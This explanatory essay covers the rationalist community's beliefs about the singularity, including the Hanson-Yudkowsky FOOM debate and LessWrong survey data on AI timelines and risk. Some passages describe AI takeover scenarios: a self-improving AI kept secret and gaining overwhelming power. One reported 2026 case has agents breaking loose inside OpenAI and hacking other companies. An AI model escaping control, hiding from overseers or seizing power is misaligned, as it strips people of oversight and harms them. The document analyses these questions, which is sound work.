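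Yudkowsky's example was sound, although a sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis called it ridiculous. The reporter argued that people find a story more plausible when it includes reasons, and that "plausible" does not mean "probable". But in the best-known experiment on this fallacy, Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky asked people which of two statements was more probable, and most chose the more detailed one. The example counts equally against vivid predictions of a singularity and vivid predictions that all will be well.

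### Why did the institute change its name?

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. Singularity University (2012) said it wanted to expand the conference and add it to its international programmes. The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name because the public might confuse the two organisations.

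The Singularity Institute became MIRI at the end of January 2013. MIRI (2013) said that it did market research before choosing the name. Researchers told it that they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and that an organisation's name should be general because its work can change. MIRI kept its mission of making sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, but it had handed its rationality work to CFAR and its conference to Singularity University.

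Some supporters had their own reasons to be glad the old name was gone. One reader commented under *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* that the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers odd first impressions. The sale left the word with Kurzweil's organisation, which stood for accelerating change. The main advocates of the intelligence explosion stopped using the word but still expected an explosion.

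### Life in the community

Around 2013 many of LessWrong's core members stopped posting there. The LessWrong Wiki gives several reasons, including new projects and the growth of the community in the Bay Area. Some writers also wanted to develop their own style without asking whether each post belonged on the site. The most successful was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who started Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and drew much of the community's attention to it.

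Members shared houses in Berkeley and nearby cities, which made it affordable to live in one of the most expensive parts of the United States. They also used the houses for dinners, talks and parties. Since MIRI and CFAR were also in Berkeley, housemates could easily be colleagues. This made it easy to start new projects, but it also meant that a person who fell out with the group could lose their friends, home and job at the same time.

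Academic fieldwork on the community is scarce, so most of the detailed descriptions come from journalists and members. Jennifer Kahn attended a CFAR workshop for *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016. She found the techniques useful for changing her own habits, but criticised the groupthink, the jargon and the lack of privacy. CFAR had also run a randomised trial with 50 participants. Those who attended a workshop became less neurotic and more confident that they could get things done. The trial relied on surveys of the participants and people close to them, so it is better evidence of how they felt than of whether they reasoned better.

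Han describes a similar closeness in the community's writing. He came to find the blogs repetitive, because their writers read the same few books, cite one another and use the same stock phrases. He thinks the community makes its members weirder by rewarding them for seeming weird. Critics often call rationalists a cult, but Han prefers "fandom", with Alexander as a father figure whose approval everyone wants. Han never attended a meetup, so his account is better evidence about the blogs than about life in the group houses.

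The wider AI safety community overlaps with the rationalists and effective altruists. In 2024 the social scientist Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that its web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions both recruit members and produce its research. LessWrong had done both since 2009. Readers learned the arguments there, some began to contribute to them, and a few later worked for the institute.

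### The institutions in 2026

LessWrong was busiest from 2011 to 2013 and quietest in 2016 and 2017, according to the site's history. A new team rebuilt the site, opened it for testing in September 2017 and added the Alignment Forum in 2018. Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, now runs both.

From late 2022 Lightcone also took over a former Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, and turned it into a conference venue called Lighthaven. Some of the money came from grants linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. In 2024 the administrators of its bankruptcy tried to recover about $5 million from Lightcone.

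CFAR held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020, then launched a revised programme in 2025. Salamon is its president.

The Extropians' list has also survived, on newer software, and its searchable archive now covers 256,000 messages over more than 20 years. One member who has posted since the early days remarked that the conversation feels different now that some of the predictions have started to come true. Members used to treat self-improving AI as a hypothetical and can now discuss examples that at least technically qualify.

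## Does rationalist thinking lead to belief in the singularity?

Many rationalists first heard about the singularity from Yudkowsky, so they may believe in it mainly because he and their friends do. Or their way of thinking may lead there, in which case careful strangers who took up the same habits would reach the same conclusion. Hanson is the nearest thing to a test case. He helped to found the community and shares its methods, but he rejects the version of the singularity that Yudkowsky made central to it. The two men argued about it on Overcoming Bias in 2008, and Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected the posts. ("Foom" is their word for a sudden intelligence explosion in a single AI.)

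Four of the community's habits of thought make the singularity easier to believe in, though none of them shows that it is likely.

### The mind as a physical process

Rationalists generally think that the mind is something the brain does, with no soul involved. This view supports the claim that superhuman AI is possible, because if one physical object can think, people could in principle build another that does. In his Scientific American interview, Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect that intelligence could go well beyond the human level. Nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, gives off about a million times as much heat as the laws of physics require. He saw no reason why the brain's software should be closer to perfect than its hardware. He also thought humans were probably near the lowest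 level of intelligence that can build a computer, since a less intelligent ancestor would have built one first if it could.

None of this shows that a better mind would be easy to build. Hanson agreed in 2008 that evolution had probably left large improvements to find, but replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. The physical view of the mind doesn't imply a date for the singularity either. Yudkowsky told the interviewer that nobody had a graph of progress towards self-improving AI, so nobody could know whether it was near or far. Many neuroscientists also think the mind is physical but don't expect a singularity.

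### Updating by Bayes's rule

People can use Bayes's rule to work out how far to change a belief, but they have to supply the starting point, or prior. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that superhuman AI is close. An AI then proves a difficult theorem, which she judges to be three times as likely if superhuman AI is close as if it isn't. Out of 100 possible worlds, superhuman AI is close in 10. If the proof turns up in 60% of those 10 worlds and 20% of the other 90, it turns up in 6 and 18 worlds, or 24 in total. Superhuman AI is close in 6 of those 24, so Ana should now think the chance is 25%.

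Ben and Cara see the same proof. Ben started at 1%, because he thinks most grand predictions about technology fail. Cara started at 10%, like Ana, but she expects AI to prove theorems long before it can do most other things. She therefore thinks the proof was only 1.2 times as likely if superhuman AI is close as if it isn't. The table shows each person's estimate after one, three and ten independent results of this kind.

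| Person | Prior | How many times likelier if superhuman AI is close | After one result | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 3 | 25% | 75% | Over 99.9% |
| Ben | 1% | 3 | 3% | 21% | 99.8% |
| Cara | 10% | 1.2 | 12% | 16% | 41% |

All three follow the rule exactly. With enough evidence, Ana and Ben will come to agree, whatever their priors. Ana and Cara will disagree for much longer because they interpret the evidence differently. Arguments about the singularity are often like Ana and Cara's, with both sides seeing the same AI progress but disagreeing about what it is a sign of.

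A low enough prior can also outweigh almost any evidence. Yudkowsky gave the interviewer the example of Mormons, who are told to expect a burning feeling in their hearts if the Book of Mormon is true. He set the book's prior at one in a billion, so a feeling that people might well get just from expecting it could not make the book credible. Someone who gives the singularity an equally low prior can dismiss the evidence for it in the same way and still be applying Bayes's rule correctly.

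Well-informed people disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. For *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. He asked them how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's estimate is equivalent to odds of 1 to 4, so a single piece of evidence four times as likely if the claim is true than if it is false would bring him to 50%. Both men thought the gap was small and that either probability was high enough to justify a serious plan.

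### Refusing to reject a claim because it sounds absurd

Yudkowsky advises people to check strange claims. To find out whether there are goblins in the closet, he told Scientific American, "you go in your closet and look" rather than reject the idea just because foolish people believe it. In the 2008 debate he imagined an observer who had watched the universe since its beginning and had just seen the first molecule copy itself. The idea that such molecules would one day lead to squirrels would have seemed insane to this observer, because nothing like a squirrel had ever existed.

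A prediction can sound absurd and still be true, which is a good reason to examine the argument for a singularity instead of laughing at it, but doesn't make the argument any stronger. Most predictions that sound absurd are wrong. If one in a thousand comes true, a person who refuses to dismiss them should still start by giving each one a 0.1% chance and wait for evidence. Taking such predictions seriously has helped rationalists at least once, since Han credits them with grasping how serious COVID-19 would be while the rest of the world played it down.

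Rationalist thinking can also stop people from changing their criteria for a strange prediction once it begins to come true. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Tabarrok (2026) quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who describes his position as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for late 2026. Aaronson asked himself whether, twenty years earlier, he would have agreed that the latest AI news looked like the beginning of a singularity, and answered "yes, absolutely". He thinks the singularity has started but is very unevenly distributed. He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

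### Multiplying small probabilities by large stakes

Rationalists and effective altruists often compare actions by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a donor can give $5 million either to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $5,000 or to a research group that would use it to lower the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million. The charity would save 1,000 people. With eight billion people alive, the research would save 8,000 on average, so it looks eight times as good, even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

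But nobody can measure a probability of one in a million. If the research lowers the danger by only one in ten million, it saves 800 lives on average, and the malaria charity is better. Such errors hardly affect the choice of a donor who also counts future generations. With 100 trillion future people at stake, the research is better even if it lowers the danger by only one in ten billion.

Hanson began the 2008 debate with a similar problem. He imagined a company called UberTool that plans to keep improving its own tools in secret until it can dominate most of the world's industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify investing. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the company had even that chance.

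Yudkowsky had already described an extreme version of the problem in a 2007 essay, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a huge number of people in another universe if the victim refuses. Suppose the victim puts the chance that this is true at one in 10²⁰. If the mugger names 10³⁰ people, paying saves 10¹⁰ lives on average, which is more than the population of the Earth. If the victim doubts the story more, the mugger can name a larger number, because a few symbols are enough to write one too large for any ordinary doubt to offset.

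Yudkowsky was sure that nobody should pay and concluded that something must be wrong with the calculation, but he could not say what. Hanson suggested a correction. If a situation involves N people, at most about one in N of them can decide what happens to all the others, so the probability of being that person should shrink in proportion to N. This cancels out the size of the threat. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that anyone who took this rule literally would still disbelieve the mugger after watching him perform miracles.

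Because of this problem, Yudkowsky defends work on AI on the grounds that the danger is fairly likely, not that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit justifies the effort. In 2011 he put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity at well over 10%, and said that if it were below 1%, people should deal with other dangers first. By that standard, believers cannot use large stakes to make up for a weak argument. Some members of the community still worried about very improbable threats, most famously Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it.

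### Habits that pull the other way

Rationalists also learn to take the outside view, which means asking how similar cases turned out before considering the details of this one. In one study, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average but took 55. They could picture the steps of the work but not everything that would interrupt it. Someone taking the outside view of the singularity would start with earlier predictions of a transformed world, such as Adams's prediction that it would come in 1921.

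For a long time, the habit of judging predictions by track records mostly counted against belief in the singularity. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) uses track records to argue for taking the belief seriously. He writes that many rationalists and effective altruists now expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, become superintelligent soon afterwards and then transform the world very quickly. He thinks people can't dismiss this as the talk of charlatans, partly because it has drawn the attention of people with impressive forecasting records. Those records are some evidence, but they come from questions that have already been answered, and nobody has a record of predicting what a superintelligence does.

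Yudkowsky also taught his readers to distrust their own group. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, another essay of 2007, he argued that any group with an unusual goal, even a good one, drifts towards cultishness because its members are human. He compared such a group to a house that stays cool only while the air conditioner is running.

A close group can badly mislead its members by repeating the same evidence. Suppose Ana, still at 10%, reads ten essays in favour of the singularity and treats each as evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She ends up more than 99.9% sure. But if all ten writers got the idea from the same source, she has seen only one piece of evidence and should be at 25%. Rationalist bloggers tend to cite one another, as Han complained, so their readers risk making this mistake. The economics writer Noah Smith reports in *Does it really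 matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an explosion, so a newcomer there could easily mistake repetition for confirmation.

Social pressure can explain why people hold a belief without showing that it is false. When the Scientific American interviewer called the singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied that you can't forecast facts by psychoanalysing people. Some people would be escapist whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming, so their escapism is little evidence either way. In the same interview he warned of a "Valley of Bad Rationality", in which a person who has corrected only some of their errors does worse than before. Someone who has learned to multiply probabilities by huge stakes, but not to check how similar predictions turned out, would be especially vulnerable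 to Pascal's mugging.

### What did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. By the broad definition, Hanson was close to being a singularitarian. Their shared methods may have led both men to these views. But they had spent years on the Extropians' list before the rationalist community existed, so their agreement could also have social causes.

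Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson also expected very fast change, but spread across the economy. He thought the most likely route was emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in detail and run a copy of it on a computer. He guessed that emulation would take two to six decades to achieve. He also expected that after the next great change in growth, the world economy would double every week to month, compared with about every 16 years at the time. Many firms would compete, copy one another and share in the gains. Yudkowsky instead pictured a small project whose AI learns to redesign itself and overtakes everyone else, so he considered Friendly AI far more urgent than Hanson did.

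Much of the debate was about which past events to compare superhuman AI with. Hanson used the arrival of humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago, each of which made growth much faster. Early humans left their rivals far behind, but farming and industry spread to latecomers, who also gained a great deal. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become harder to keep secret, and he expected the same of AI.

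Hanson also had a real-life example of UberTool. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make better tools, which would help make still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few great ideas, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

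Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions had not done enough to speed up further inventions. He gave the example of a man who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays every year, so his income rises once and then stays the same. For his income to grow exponentially, he would have to keep reinvesting the payments, just as an AI would have to use each gain in intelligence to find the next. Yudkowsky thought the best comparisons for such an AI were the origin of life and the emergence of the human mind, which nobody could have predicted by extending earlier trends.

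Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for familiar kinds of project, on which people are usually too optimistic. For something truly new, he thought people would only argue about which cases were similar, which he later called "reference class tennis". He preferred to reason about causes and draw rough conclusions. For example, human engineers produce new technology at the speed of human thought, so he expected minds that ran a million times faster to produce it faster, though he could not say by how much.

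Hanson answered that every argument ignores some features of a case, and that people should prefer simplifications with a history of success. He said economists had tested theirs on real growth for decades, while Yudkowsky had made up his own. Yudkowsky protested that this ruled out his main point in advance, because no economist had data on minds that redesign themselves. He also complained that Hanson treated AIs as black boxes that behaved like humans but cost less.

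Each had found a real weakness in the other's method. As Hanson warned, people can easily invent a theory that fits the past and then fails to predict anything. But theories tested only on human economies could miss whatever is new about AI, and no one could tell from their long record.

The part of the debate that came closest to being testable was about what makes a mind intelligent. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the mind's basic design, which a few deep insights might greatly improve. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the huge stock of knowledge and skills people have accumulated over history. He calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's ability, would make it about a million times more capable. But he thought it would have to grow by about twenty powers of ten, or more than sixty doublings, to overpower the world.

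Yudkowsky replied that much of this growth could come after the AI had developed nanotechnology. He said the AI might take some years to reach a critical point, and would then need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold to develop nanotechnology. He added that even an explosion lasting two years would support his argument. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought its makers might keep it secret for that long.

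### Why couldn't they agree?

Both men knew of a theorem that made their disagreement awkward. Two perfectly rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they share the same prior and know each other's current estimates. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin. Suppose Ana has evidence that makes her 80% sure that a fair coin landed heads, or odds of 4 to 1. She tells Ben, who combines her estimate with his own evidence and tells her he now puts heads at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. His evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1, so Ana should move to 25% as well.

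But Ben may think Ana is overconfident and count her evidence as only 2 to 1. Then his own evidence favours tails by just 6 to 1. If Ana believes he was wrong to discount hers, she combines her 4 to 1 for heads with his 6 to 1 for tails and gets odds of 4 to 6 for heads, or 40%. They have shared everything they know about the coin and still disagree about it because they differ on how far to trust Ana. Yudkowsky thought that real arguments between rationalists usually break down at this point, in "psychoanalysis and noise".

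When they debated in 2008, Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky's scenario was flattering to would-be Einsteins, and Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson had unstated reasons for disliking his conclusions. They debated again in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand, and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Many had become undecided, and Hanson told them this was the right response.

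### How does the debate look now?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review posted in 2023, compared the two men's side predictions with later events. The reviewer asked whose readers would have been more surprised by those events.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Who looked better in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
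| Will brain emulations or AI come first? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes, once their designs become similar | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI help other projects? | Yes | Not much | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or on better algorithms? | Computing power | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that humans have built up? | Yes | Much less, given the right architecture | Unclear |

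Yudkowsky's worst error was his rough estimate that a desktop computer of 2008, or perhaps even of 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human. The last row is unclear because the evidence is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. The reviewer put Hanson slightly ahead overall and took this as support for relying on ideas that have already made successful predictions. But clear predictions were hard to find in the 700 pages, and some readers disputed the verdicts.

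Hanson did worse on timing. In 2008 he agreed with most older AI researchers that writing AI programs directly would not succeed for many decades. By 2025 AI agents were doing software tasks that take people hours, while brain emulation still seemed remote.

Yudkowsky now emphasises how quickly people can lose control of AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2026 post about the year since his book appeared, Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien (2026) describe agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI began to explain this publicly only at the end of July. These events support Yudkowsky's old fear that AIs could do a lot before most people noticed, but they don't show one project leaving all the others behind. The post also names coding agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and rivals advancing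 together is closer to what Hanson expected.

Hanson has continued to compare AI with things people already live with, arguing that large organisations are in effect superintelligences and that competition keeps them tolerable. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that AIs will become much more intelligent than any organisation, so the difficulty of managing a group of people is little evidence of the difficulty of controlling AIs. It identifies Hanson's doubt about rapid self-improvement as a major source of the disagreement, as it was in 2008.

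Fast AI progress alone should not change either side's view much, because Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected machine intelligence to bring rapid change. The size of the leading project's advantage is better evidence. If it grows as AI takes over more of the research, that will support Yudkowsky's view. If rivals keep catching up within months, Hanson's estimate of less than 1% will look more reasonable.

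## How many rationalists hold singularitarian beliefs?

About half the people who fill in LessWrong's surveys expect a singularity by 2060. About a quarter say without reservation that they belong to the AI alignment community, the people working to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The organisers have never asked about all four singularitarian claims together, but a reasonable guess is that between a quarter and a half of respondents are singularitarians in the broad sense, which includes people who want to delay or prevent superhuman AI.

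### When do they expect it?

LessWrong users have surveyed one another since 2009. LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of the survey posts, credits the early results to Scott Alexander and those since 2022 to a user called Screwtape. In recent years the question has been "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" For surveys from 2022 onwards, the table leaves out a few implausible answers, such as years already past.

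| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Middle half of answers | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 | Not reported | 58 |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 | 2050 to 2150 | 69 |
| 2022 (taken in early 2023) | 186 | 2043 | 2035 to 2060 | 20 |
| 2023 | 558 | 2040 | 2033 to 2060 | 17 |
| 2024 | 279 | 2040 | 2032 to 2060 | 16 |

Among people who named a year, a quarter in 2011 expected a singularity within 39 years, while three quarters in 2024 expected one within 36. The median date moved from 2080 to 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date of 2045.

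These figures leave out everyone who skipped the question. In 2024, 193 of the 279 respondents gave a usable year. Three quarters of 193 is about 145 people, or 52% of all respondents. The same calculation gives 53% for both 2022 and 2023. Some people may have skipped the question because they think a singularity will never happen, and others because they were in a hurry.

The early wording was also ambiguous. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60% chance that a singularity will ever happen. She could name the year by which the total chance reaches 50%, or the year by which it reaches 30%, which is her halfway point if a singularity happens. A later version explicitly asked for the second kind of year, so even someone who thought a singularity very unlikely could name an early year.

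Kevin Kelly, the writer who criticised Kurzweil's charts, suspected that people tend to predict wonderful technologies just in time to benefit from them. The 2011 answers don't fit that suspicion, because the median respondent was 25 and would be 94 in 2080. In 2024 the median respondent was 31 and would be 47 in 2040, so the newer dates could reflect wishful thinking. They could equally reflect people noticing that AI was improving quickly.

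### Do they expect a sudden change?

In the 2023 survey, Screwtape also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the median date for the singularity, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2026 to 2035. The gap between the medians hints at how fast respondents expected the transition to be, though none of the surveys included a question about this.

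Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within months of expert-level AI should give nearly the same year for both. The ten-year gap between the medians suggests that many respondents expect something slower, but it doesn't prove this. The two medians may come from different people, and 31 respondents thought AI had already reached expert level by 2023, which suggests that they read the question loosely. There is no later figure to compare because the 2024 results don't include the question.

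### How worried are they?

In 2011, two years after LessWrong opened, survey respondents chose the global risk they feared most. An engineered pandemic came first with 17.8%, followed by unfriendly AI with 16.5% and nuclear war with 13.9%. By 2022 the survey no longer included this question either, so it is hard to say how the ranking changed.

The organisers have kept asking about catastrophe in general, but the results are easy to misread. In 2011 they asked how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. The median was 80%, implying a 20% chance of such a catastrophe. *2022 Survey Results* gives a median of 70% under the label "Global Catastrophic Risk", and the 2023 figure was 65%. The label can make these later figures look like probabilities of catastrophe, which would mean respondents had become far more pessimistic since 2011.

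Respondents were almost certainly still giving the chance of survival. One later complained that the question contained two negations, and the 2024 results include a version marked "fixed". Subtracting the earlier figures from 100% gives a median chance of catastrophe of 20% in 2011, 30% in 2022 and 35% in 2023, so the 30% in the fixed 2024 results is a modest rise since 2011. The middle half of the 2024 answers ranged from 10% to 65%, and the question covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI.

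People who work on AI risk disagree just as widely. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes figures from a 2021 survey sent to about 117 such people. Respondents estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Among the 27 who named their employer, the five from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, gave an average of 80%, and the other 22 gave 28%. Five people are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is large enough to make MIRI's views a poor guide to those of the rest of the field.

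### How many act on the belief?

In 2024, 24% of those who answered said they belonged to the AI alignment community, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. About 15% worked in AI or studied it, compared with 4% in 2011. Some of that rise must come from the growth of the AI industry, and the figure does not distinguish people who build chatbots for a bank from people who study how to control a superintelligence.

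Nobody has published a count of how many people who expect an early singularity are also in the alignment community. The two groups probably overlap a great deal, since someone who thought superhuman AI was centuries away would have little reason to join the alignment community. But some people work on alignment because of nearer dangers, and others expect a singularity and do nothing about it.

Many users also come to LessWrong for topics other than AI. In 2023, survey respondents rated from 1 to 10 how good it had been for the world that the site had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content. The median rating was 7, but a fifth of respondents gave it 4 or less. AI content was a common answer both to what people liked best about the site and to what they liked least.

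The survey organiser's priorities have moved in the same direction. In *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), he proposed dropping the questions about language models and adding more tests of reasoning, such as whether respondents fall for the conjunction fallacy. He wanted the survey to also serve as a yearly check on whether the community makes people more rational.

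### Transhumanism and other unusual beliefs

The surveys measure transhumanism through specific predictions. One is that someone alive today will live to 1,000. Another concerns cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them.

| Median answer, except in the last row | 2011 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone now alive will live to 1,000 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 25% |
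| An average person frozen today will be revived | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| We are living in a computer simulation | 5% | 11% | 10% | 15% |
| A supernatural God created the universe | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of respondents signed up for cryonics | 4.3% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

Most respondents take these ideas seriously without believing them. Cryonics could be worth buying even at a 10% chance of revival, and more than half of the 2011 respondents were considering it, but very few had signed up. Answers also varied by sex and age. In 2011 men put the chance that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000 at 25% on average, while women put it at 9%. Older respondents were more sceptical of transhumanist predictions in general.

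Belief in a singularity has changed much more than belief in cryonics. Progress in AI is a more likely cause than growing enthusiasm for futuristic ideas in general, which should have raised both. A change in who answers the surveys could also have contributed.

In 2024, 78% of respondents were atheists, including those who call themselves spiritual, compared with 83% in 2011. One person in 2024 gave "AI" as their religion. In 2022 the organiser asked whether LessWrong is a cult, and 10% said yes, 27% maybe and 63% no. That survey also contained several jokes, so some of the yes answers may not be serious.

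### Who answers the surveys?

People choose whether to answer these surveys, which can badly distort the results. Suppose 300 of 1,000 readers expect a singularity by 2060. If 20% of them respond but only 10% of the others do, the sample will contain 60 believers and 70 others. Believers will then make up 46% of the sample, although they are 30% of the readers.

The sample has also changed. It peaked at 3,083 people in 2016, fell to 61 in 2020 and was 279 in 2024. In 2024, 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, up from 23% in 2011, and just over half had taken an earlier survey. The recent results therefore probably reflect committed members more than the early results did. Even so, 46% of those who answered in 2024 firmly considered themselves members of the LessWrong community, 42% said "sorta" and 12% said no. Almost two thirds had never been to a LessWrong meetup.

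The reader surveys of Scott Alexander's blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor Astral Codex Ten, reach far more people. The 2019 survey had 8,171 respondents, and *ACX Survey Results 2024* and *ACX Survey Results 2025* each report nearly 6,000. In the 2025 survey, 13% of those who answered identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no.

The 13% come to 700 people, more than twice the size of the 2024 LessWrong sample. The sortas add another 2,400. They are probably less interested in AI than LessWrong's regulars, in which case the share of singularitarians among rationalists depends heavily on whether they count as rationalists.

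### Are rationalists unusual?

Rationalists used to expect these changes later than many specialists did. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, a collection of forecasts about human-level AI, includes two conference polls from the same years as the first LessWrong surveys. For later years, the closest match is a series of surveys in which the researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues asked people who publish AI research when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *2022 AI expert survey results* gives the respondents' combined answer for 2022, and Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers the following year.

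| Group | Year asked | Event | Date by which it is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 attendees of a conference on general AI | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2040 |
| LessWrong | 2009 | Singularity | 2067 |
| 35 attendees of a conference on AI's impacts | 2011 | Human-level AI | 2050 |
| LessWrong | 2011 | Singularity | 2080 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2059 |
| LessWrong | 2022 | Singularity | 2043 |
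| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |
| LessWrong | 2023 | AI does experts' intellectual tasks | 2030 |
| LessWrong | 2023 | Singularity | 2040 |

The conference-goers of 2009 and 2011 were mostly enthusiasts, so they were probably more optimistic than AI researchers as a whole. A singularity might also come some time after human-level AI. Still, these figures don't suggest that early LessWrong users expected it unusually soon. By 2022 they gave earlier dates than the researchers, but the gap then shrank from 16 years to seven because the researchers revised their dates faster. The 2030 date is less comparable, since it covers only intellectual work and the researchers also had to consider physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

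The median researcher in 2022 gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Almost half gave at least 10%, and a quarter gave zero. The later survey again found about 5%. AlexChalk (2025) quoted that figure in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* when asking other forum users for newer studies. LessWrong's 30% is six times as high, but it includes every kind of catastrophe and stops at 2100, so the true difference could be much smaller.

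### Singularitarians outside the community

Nobody has counted Kurzweil's followers, though they may well outnumber the rationalists. AI Impacts lists a 2007 poll of 888 people, apparently followers of futurism, whose median date for human-level AI fell between 2030 and 2050. That is at least 17 years earlier than the date LessWrong gave for the singularity in 2009.

The British futurist David Wood still uses the old word with pride, and has "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he defines it by six views about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI with as much common sense and general knowledge as any human:

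1. AGI is possible.
2. It could arrive within a few decades.
3. It would fundamentally change human existence.
4. It would be very hard to control once it began to emerge.
5. Some of the possible outcomes would be deeply harmful.
6. Others would be profoundly good.

The first three match the first three singularitarian claims. The others support the fourth claim, that people should act, because nobody would need to if either a good or a bad outcome were certain. Wood is closer to Yudkowsky than to Kurzweil on the danger, though unlike Yudkowsky he doesn't regard disaster as nearly certain. Like Bostrom in 1998, he points out that very intelligent people are not always ethical, and he adds that an AGI might treat humans as builders treat an ant colony on a construction site. Even a machine with good values could have faults, or a company in a hurry might switch off its safeguards.

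On timing, Wood recalls that the physicist Lord Kelvin declared in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. Seventeen years later, two pilots flew nonstop across the Atlantic. The story is a good warning against ruling out a breakthrough, but it doesn't show how likely one is, since confident experts have also predicted inventions that never came. Wood says only that AGI "could" arrive within decades.

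### Why did rationalists stop using the word?

The rationalist community has almost stopped describing itself as "singularitarian". In 2022 about 104 people answered a question about related communities. One wrote in "Transhumanism", and apparently nobody wrote in singularitarianism. In 2023 respondents rated how well seven labels fitted them, including "rationalist", "effective altruist" and "longtermist" (someone who gives great weight to the distant future), but not "singularitarian". LessWrong's entry on singularitarianism was last edited on 31 January 2013, apparently to insert the Singularity Institute's new name.

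No survey covers why rationalists dropped the word "singularitarian", but there are several likely reasons. Yudkowsky's activist definition from 2000 no longer fitted him or anyone else who had come to fear superhuman AI. After the Singularity Institute changed its name, a rationalist who used the word also risked sounding like a follower of Kurzweil. Hype may also have put people off, and Wood calls it part of a "Singularity Shadow" that obscures the serious case.

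Rationalists also now use more precise terms: "timelines" for when powerful AI will arrive, "takeoff speed" for how quickly it will improve, and "alignment" for the problem of giving it good goals. A rationalist can say that she expects superhuman AI by 2035, a slow takeoff and a 10% chance of disaster, which tells her friends much more than calling herself a singularitarian would.

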